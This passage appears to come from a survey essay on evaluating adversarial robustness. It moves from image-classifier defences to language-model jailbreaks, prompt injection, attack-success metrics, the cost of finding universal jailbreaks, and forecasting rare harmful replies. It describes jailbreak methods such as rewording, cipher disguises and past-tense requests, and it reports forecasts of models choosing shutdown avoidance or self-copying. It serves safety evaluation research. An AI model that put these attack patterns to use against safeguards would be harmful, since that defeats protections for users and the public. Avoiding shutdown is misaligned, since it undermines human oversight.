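In the comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, this threshold was 7.1%, so S must have been about 13 times C. Their defence, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked copy. They also tested a version of Madry's defence, which made fewer ordinary errors than logit pairing and resisted attacks better than the undefended network. But it was never the best choice, because the undefended network did better when attackers were rare and logit pairing did better when they were common.

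The threshold depends on the strength of the attack, which took only ten steps. If a stronger attack had halved S, the threshold would have been 13%. Jung and Szyller list a later evaluation of logit pairing among work that has broken published defences, so the 7.1% threshold was probably too low.

Recent figures partly support each side. Salvatore's undefended CIFAR-10 network got 94.78% of ordinary pictures right but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Jung and Szyller's network, which used Madry's defence without canaries, got 84.22% of ordinary pictures right and had a robust accuracy of 49.43%. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different designs.

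| | Undefended | Madry's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary pictures | 5.2% | 15.8% |
| Error under attack | 100% | 50.6% |
| Mean tries to first error, unaltered pictures | 19 | 6 |
| Mean tries to first error, altered pictures | 1 | 2 |

By Goodfellow's formula, the defence is worth having if attackers send more than about 18% of the inputs. It also helps a great deal against an attacker who must use one particular picture, because about half of all pictures become safe from the attack used in the test.

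The defence has little value against an attacker who can try many pictures and needs only one error. With it, someone who can compute perturbations needs one extra picture on average, and someone who can only submit ordinary pictures succeeds after six tries instead of 19. The view of Gilmer and colleagues fits both cases better. Goodfellow's objection still applies if an error is useful only when the attacker can reproduce it at will, because a perturbation attack does that more reliably than a search through ordinary pictures.

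### When the freer attacker looks weaker

The check for hardness inversion, in which an attacker with more options seems to do worse, works for several kinds of option. If the classifier, the scoring and the number of attempts stay the same, the success rate should not fall when the attacker

- can pick from a pool instead of having to use one picture from it,
- can submit anything instead of only altered versions of the pool,
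- can make larger changes,
- can see inside the classifier, or
- can accept any wrong label instead of one particular label.

Gilmer and colleagues found published results that fail this check. Some papers report that a defence does better against attackers who can inspect it than against those who can't. Others report higher accuracy against attackers who accept any wrong label than against those who need a particular one.

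The simplest fix is to count every success of the more restricted attacker as a success for the freer one. Suppose that an attack seeking a specific error fools a classifier on 45 of 100 pictures, and an attack that accepts any error fools it on only 40. If 30 pictures are common to both sets, an attacker who accepts any error can succeed on at least 55. Scionis and colleagues build this into their method. They run attacks towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels, count any misclassification that results, and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. Adding another attack can therefore never raise the estimate of robustness.

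The same repair works for the choice of input. A test on given pictures may produce an altered picture of a bird that the classifier confidently labels a bicycle. If the judges agree that the picture unambiguously shows a bird, the classifier has already failed the free-choice test.

Results that pass the check may still be wrong. The attacks on given pictures and the free search could both find nothing because of the trick with noise and rounding. Passing therefore doesn't show that either search was strong enough, although the check can reveal a search that was too weak for the freer attacker.

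## Language models, where the user writes the prompt

A chatbot uses a *language model*, which takes a text, called a *prompt*, and writes a reply. The user can type anything as the prompt, so any hostile user seems to be a chosen-input attacker. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon. A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or a method of writing prompts, that gets a forbidden answer anyway.

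### Harm that does not depend on the prompt

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attacker's freedom in choosing prompts to what counts as an error. An image classifier errs when its label doesn't match the image, so an attacker who swaps a cat for a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing. Researchers therefore started from a given picture and limited the changes to keep the correct label the same. With a language model, working instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them. Because the attacker has no label to preserve, researchers have no natural starting prompt and no natural limit on how much the attacker may change it.

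When the user writes the prompt, the attack is what was called the free-choice game for classifiers, and the allowed set A contains every possible text. The content constraint applies to the reply instead of the input. A jailbreak prompt can be gibberish if the reply is useful to the attacker, whereas a spammer's message has to sell something.

Rando and colleagues think progress is much harder when attackers can write any prompt. Adversarial training and certificates both rely on a limit on how much an attacker can change an input. Without that limit, developers train models on known attacks or add filters for harmful text. Researchers also have more trouble telling whether an attack has worked, because "harmful" has no formal definition and they usually use another language model to judge.

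Some researchers think defending models against attack has become easier with language models, a view Rando and colleagues discuss. An image classifier must label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. The reply is that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless, and that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways.

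However, harm sometimes depends on the prompt. Rando and colleagues mention a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text. The reply contains the text, but the user already had it. Anthropic gives a more important example in its 2026 description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Security professionals write programs that exploit software flaws as part of authorised tests, and criminals write the same programs. Anthropic says the difference is who does the work and with what authority. It plans to block such requests from everybody until it can identify legitimate users. This makes the rule independent of the prompt, but it also blocks honest users.

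### When the request or the task is given

An attacker may need the answer to one particular question but be free to word it in any way, much as Zhang's attacker had to use a particular dog but could photograph it from any angle. The permitted set S(x₀) then contains every prompt that would get that answer.

An attacker limited to one harmful request can still choose how to word it, and even harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly affect the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them, and estimated how often small open models would answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 28% chance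 with the worst rewording.

In a *prompt injection*, more of the input is fixed. A user asks an AI agent to do something, such as summarise a web page, and an outsider has hidden instructions in the page. The outsider chooses neither the user's task nor the rest of what the agent reads, so the attack again has a fixed starting input. Whether an action is wrong also depends on that input. Sending an email is right if the user asked for it and wrong if only the web page did. Rando and colleagues agree that success is often easy to check in this case, but they still class the attacker as unbounded, because the inserted text can say anything and the change to the input has no size limit.

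Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success here. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If each attempt through the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 86% within ten attempts. Some cases must therefore be much harder than others, and an attacker who can plant text in many places benefits from the easy ones.

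Proofs are still possible when the input is given and the change to it is small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) studies models that judge text written by someone else. It proves that, for small changes, a model's vulnerability is at most one minus the average probability that its verdict stays the same after such a change. For other attacks, the thesis offers only a model fitted to experimental results.

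### Each request, any request or every request

Suppose a tester has a list of forbidden requests and several jailbreak methods. One measure is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds. This measure is appropriate for an attacker who needs a particular answer, if that request is about as hard as the others on the list. Another is whether the attacker succeeds on any request, which is enough for a troll who wants an embarrassing screenshot. A third is whether a single method works on all or nearly all the requests, which would make it a *universal jailbreak*.

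These can give very different results for the same model. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested an attack that disguises requests in a made-up code, trying 36 combinations of settings on 100 harmful requests. The last column below counts the combinations that worked on more than 75% of the requests, a threshold some testers use to call an attack "universal".

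| Model | Average combination | Best combination | At least one of the 36 | Universal combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0 |

The Llama model has no universal jailbreak by this test, and the best combination of settings fails on 83 requests. But an attacker who can try all 36 combinations succeeds on 43 requests, and one who would accept an answer to any request on the list is certain to succeed. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the average, best and combined figures because different settings work on different requests.

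Many papers use "attack success rate" for different measures. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a common version that counts a request as a success if any of up to K replies is harmful. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, this rate is 1% with one reply and about 60% with 90. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports the share of all replies that are harmful, alongside the share for the same requests without an attack. In the example, the rate under attack stays at 1% however many replies the tester collects. *The Great Pretender* (2026) includes the required number of repeated successes in its definition, so a single lucky success doesn't count. This can make the rate much lower for the same attack.

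Angell and colleagues showed how much repeated sampling matters, even without a jailbreak. They gave five small models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. For each request, they first took the reply each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 replies.

| Model | Harmful single reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
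| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can also change which model looks safer. The larger Llama model gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples.

### What developers and institutes report

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect serious attackers to need many answers. Anthropic explained in a May 2025 report that somebody trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would probably need answers to dozens of queries over weeks or months. To use invented numbers, if an attacker needs 30 answers and finding a separate jailbreak for each takes two hours, the search takes 60 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes ten hours to find would save 50 of them.

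The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how long this search takes its experts. Computer Weekly reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the time differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given them all the same result.

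The time also depends on the request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, gave times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. An average over requests of both kinds would hide this difference.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026 on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Their 67 building blocks for jailbreaks could form more than 100 million combinations, of which they tried 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one field.

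| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. It is a statistical lower limit because none of the random combinations tried worked, but up to about three in 1,000 could still work. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's replies, so an attacker who uses one might succeed for less. The 75% threshold would also exclude a method that worked on 70% of requests, even though it would get an attacker most of the answers they needed.

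Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports results for harmful requests separately from those for prompt injection. It also says that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 that unlocks cyberattacks.

That rating comes from a draft scale on which Anthropic scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A method that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth, so the scale mainly measures universal jailbreaks. But Anthropic can raise the overall rating if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a serious new flaw in widely used software.

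### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

A test may cover a few hundred prompts, while a popular model receives billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the results of a large number of queries from a small test, even when that test found no failures.

A language model's replies are partly random, so the same query may produce a given behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical, in only some of them. The *elicitation probability* p(x) of a query x is the share of replies that show the behaviour. A query that has failed 100 times may have a p(x) of one in a thousand or one in a million. This probability measures how close a failed attack came to success, as distance from the decision boundary does for an image.

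Over n queries, Jones and colleagues call the largest p(x) the *worst-query risk*. To forecast it, they convert each probability into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. They assume that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above s falls along a straight line:

log(share of queries above s) = a·s + b, where a is negative

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. This line fits one of them, known as the Gumbel pattern. The share of queries above the top 1 in n is 1/n, so the score at that point is

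s(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

Each tenfold increase in n along such a line divides −log p by the same number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the top 1 in 1,000 has one of about one in 5.6 million. In base 10, −log p has fallen by a quarter, from 9 to 6.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.8, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in 6,300.

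To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. Sampling enough replies to measure tiny probabilities would have taken too much computation, so they mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This misses harmful replies with other wording.

Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 queries, made from tests of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to sets of 10,000 to 90,000, the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten). If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

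The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight-line method errs on the side of caution. But a developer would still be falsely reassured by about a third of its forecasts, which matters more than overestimation because it could lead them to release an unsafe model.

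In a smaller test with 10,000 queries, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5.

A model can be unsafe at scale even when its riskiest query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 500,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined chance separately from the risk of the riskiest query. Their forecasts, made from tests of 1,000 queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

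### Attackers who learn from the replies

All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues call their attackers "non-adaptive" and say that real attackers may adjust their queries to the target model. In the experiment, a model generated each query from the same instruction, without access to the target's replies to the others.

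An attacker who does see the replies can concentrate on the best prompts. In the invented example, the worst of 100,000 queries has a one in 6,300 chance of success, and a fixed distribution would produce one like it only about once in 100,000 draws. An attacker who has found that query can submit it repeatedly, with an even chance of success after about 4,400 tries, and variants of it may do better. The classifier of the two spheres showed how large the gap between random and chosen inputs can be. It made no errors on millions of random points, but a deliberate search found some.

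FAR.AI's results suggest a similar gap for language models. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those experts built from the same building blocks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Although the experts had not tailored their combinations to either model, a forecast based on the random combinations would have been far too low for an attacker with their knowledge.

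Jones and colleagues note that trying to predict harm by deliberately searching for failures can turn up ones too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Their forecasts are better suited to settings where nobody is attacking the model. In one experiment, they varied the standing instructions that businesses give a model and forecast the highest chance that it would pick multiple-choice answers in which it sought power, avoided being shut down or copied itself elsewhere. The average error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Nobody in that setting is looking for the worst instruction, so it is more reasonable to assume a fixed distribution of instructions.

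### Measuring a one in 10,000 chance

Forecasts of this kind need good estimates of p(x), which take many samples to get for whole replies. If a harmful reply has a one in 10,000 chance, a set of 500 samples will contain none 95% of the time. In April 2026, Angell and colleagues published a method that can measure such a chance with about 500 samples.

The method samples replies from an unsafe version of the model, made by changing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful replies. Each harmful reply gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average weight, counting harmless replies as zero, is an estimate of p(x), the probability that the original model gives a harmful reply. Suppose only one reply is harmful, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half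 the time. Its weight is 1/5,000. It appears in half the samples, so the average is 1/10,000, which matches its probability under the original model.

The technique is called importance sampling. In tests, it matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The tester needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. The technique also relies on another model to recognise harmful replies, and that model can be wrong.

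Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the risk of the worst query in a new set. If F is the share of test queries whose risk is at most some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is 1 − Fⁿ. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings, using 30% to make predictions and 70% to check them, and the predictions were accurate. But because the division was random, most requests had rewordings in both groups, so this was an easier test than predicting the risk of entirely new requests. Like the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, the method also assumes that both groups come from the same distribution.

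Three other papers from 2026 extend these methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimates how often prompts produce a rare behaviour without access to the model's internals. It also identifies the kinds of prompt that cause the most severe cases, which would be more useful to an attacker than the average prompt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead trains the model so that its highest risk scores are easier to forecast from a small sample.

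### The case for narrower tests

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) accept much of Rando's diagnosis. They argue that researchers should respond by splitting the problem into smaller, measurable parts, in addition to testing whole systems.

One of their proposals is to test a single, easily recognised harm, such as whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, because a program can check for slurs more reliably than a model can judge harm in general. Another is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when the prompt contains a hidden phrase. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists, so if an attack finds none, its search method is inadequate. Image researchers had a similar check, because an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. Schwinn and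 colleagues say that this check no longer works for language models, where even unlimited automatic attacks often fail and people find jailbreaks that programs miss.

Neither proposal requires a fixed prompt or a limit on changes to it. Cryptographers had already shown that a game can be exact even if the attacker may choose any input. For example, anyone can check whether a forged signature is valid. Much of the difficulty that Rando and colleagues describe therefore comes from the vague definition of harm. A narrower definition could remove that part of the difficulty without restricting the attacker, although the size of the search would remain a problem.

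Rando and colleagues also favour well-defined problems for research aimed at scientific understanding. They mention jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length or to small changes in a sentence, which would restore something like the old limit on perturbations. For research on real security, they think demonstrating a clear and immediate harm can be enough, even if nobody can measure it precisely.

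Schwinn and colleagues raise the main objection to their own position, that models could improve on simplified tests and remain open to real attacks. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed when somebody changed the colours. Language models that had withstood automatic attacks gave forbidden answers when people put the request in the past tense. This change keeps the content of the request, and a test of slurs or secret keys might never have included it.
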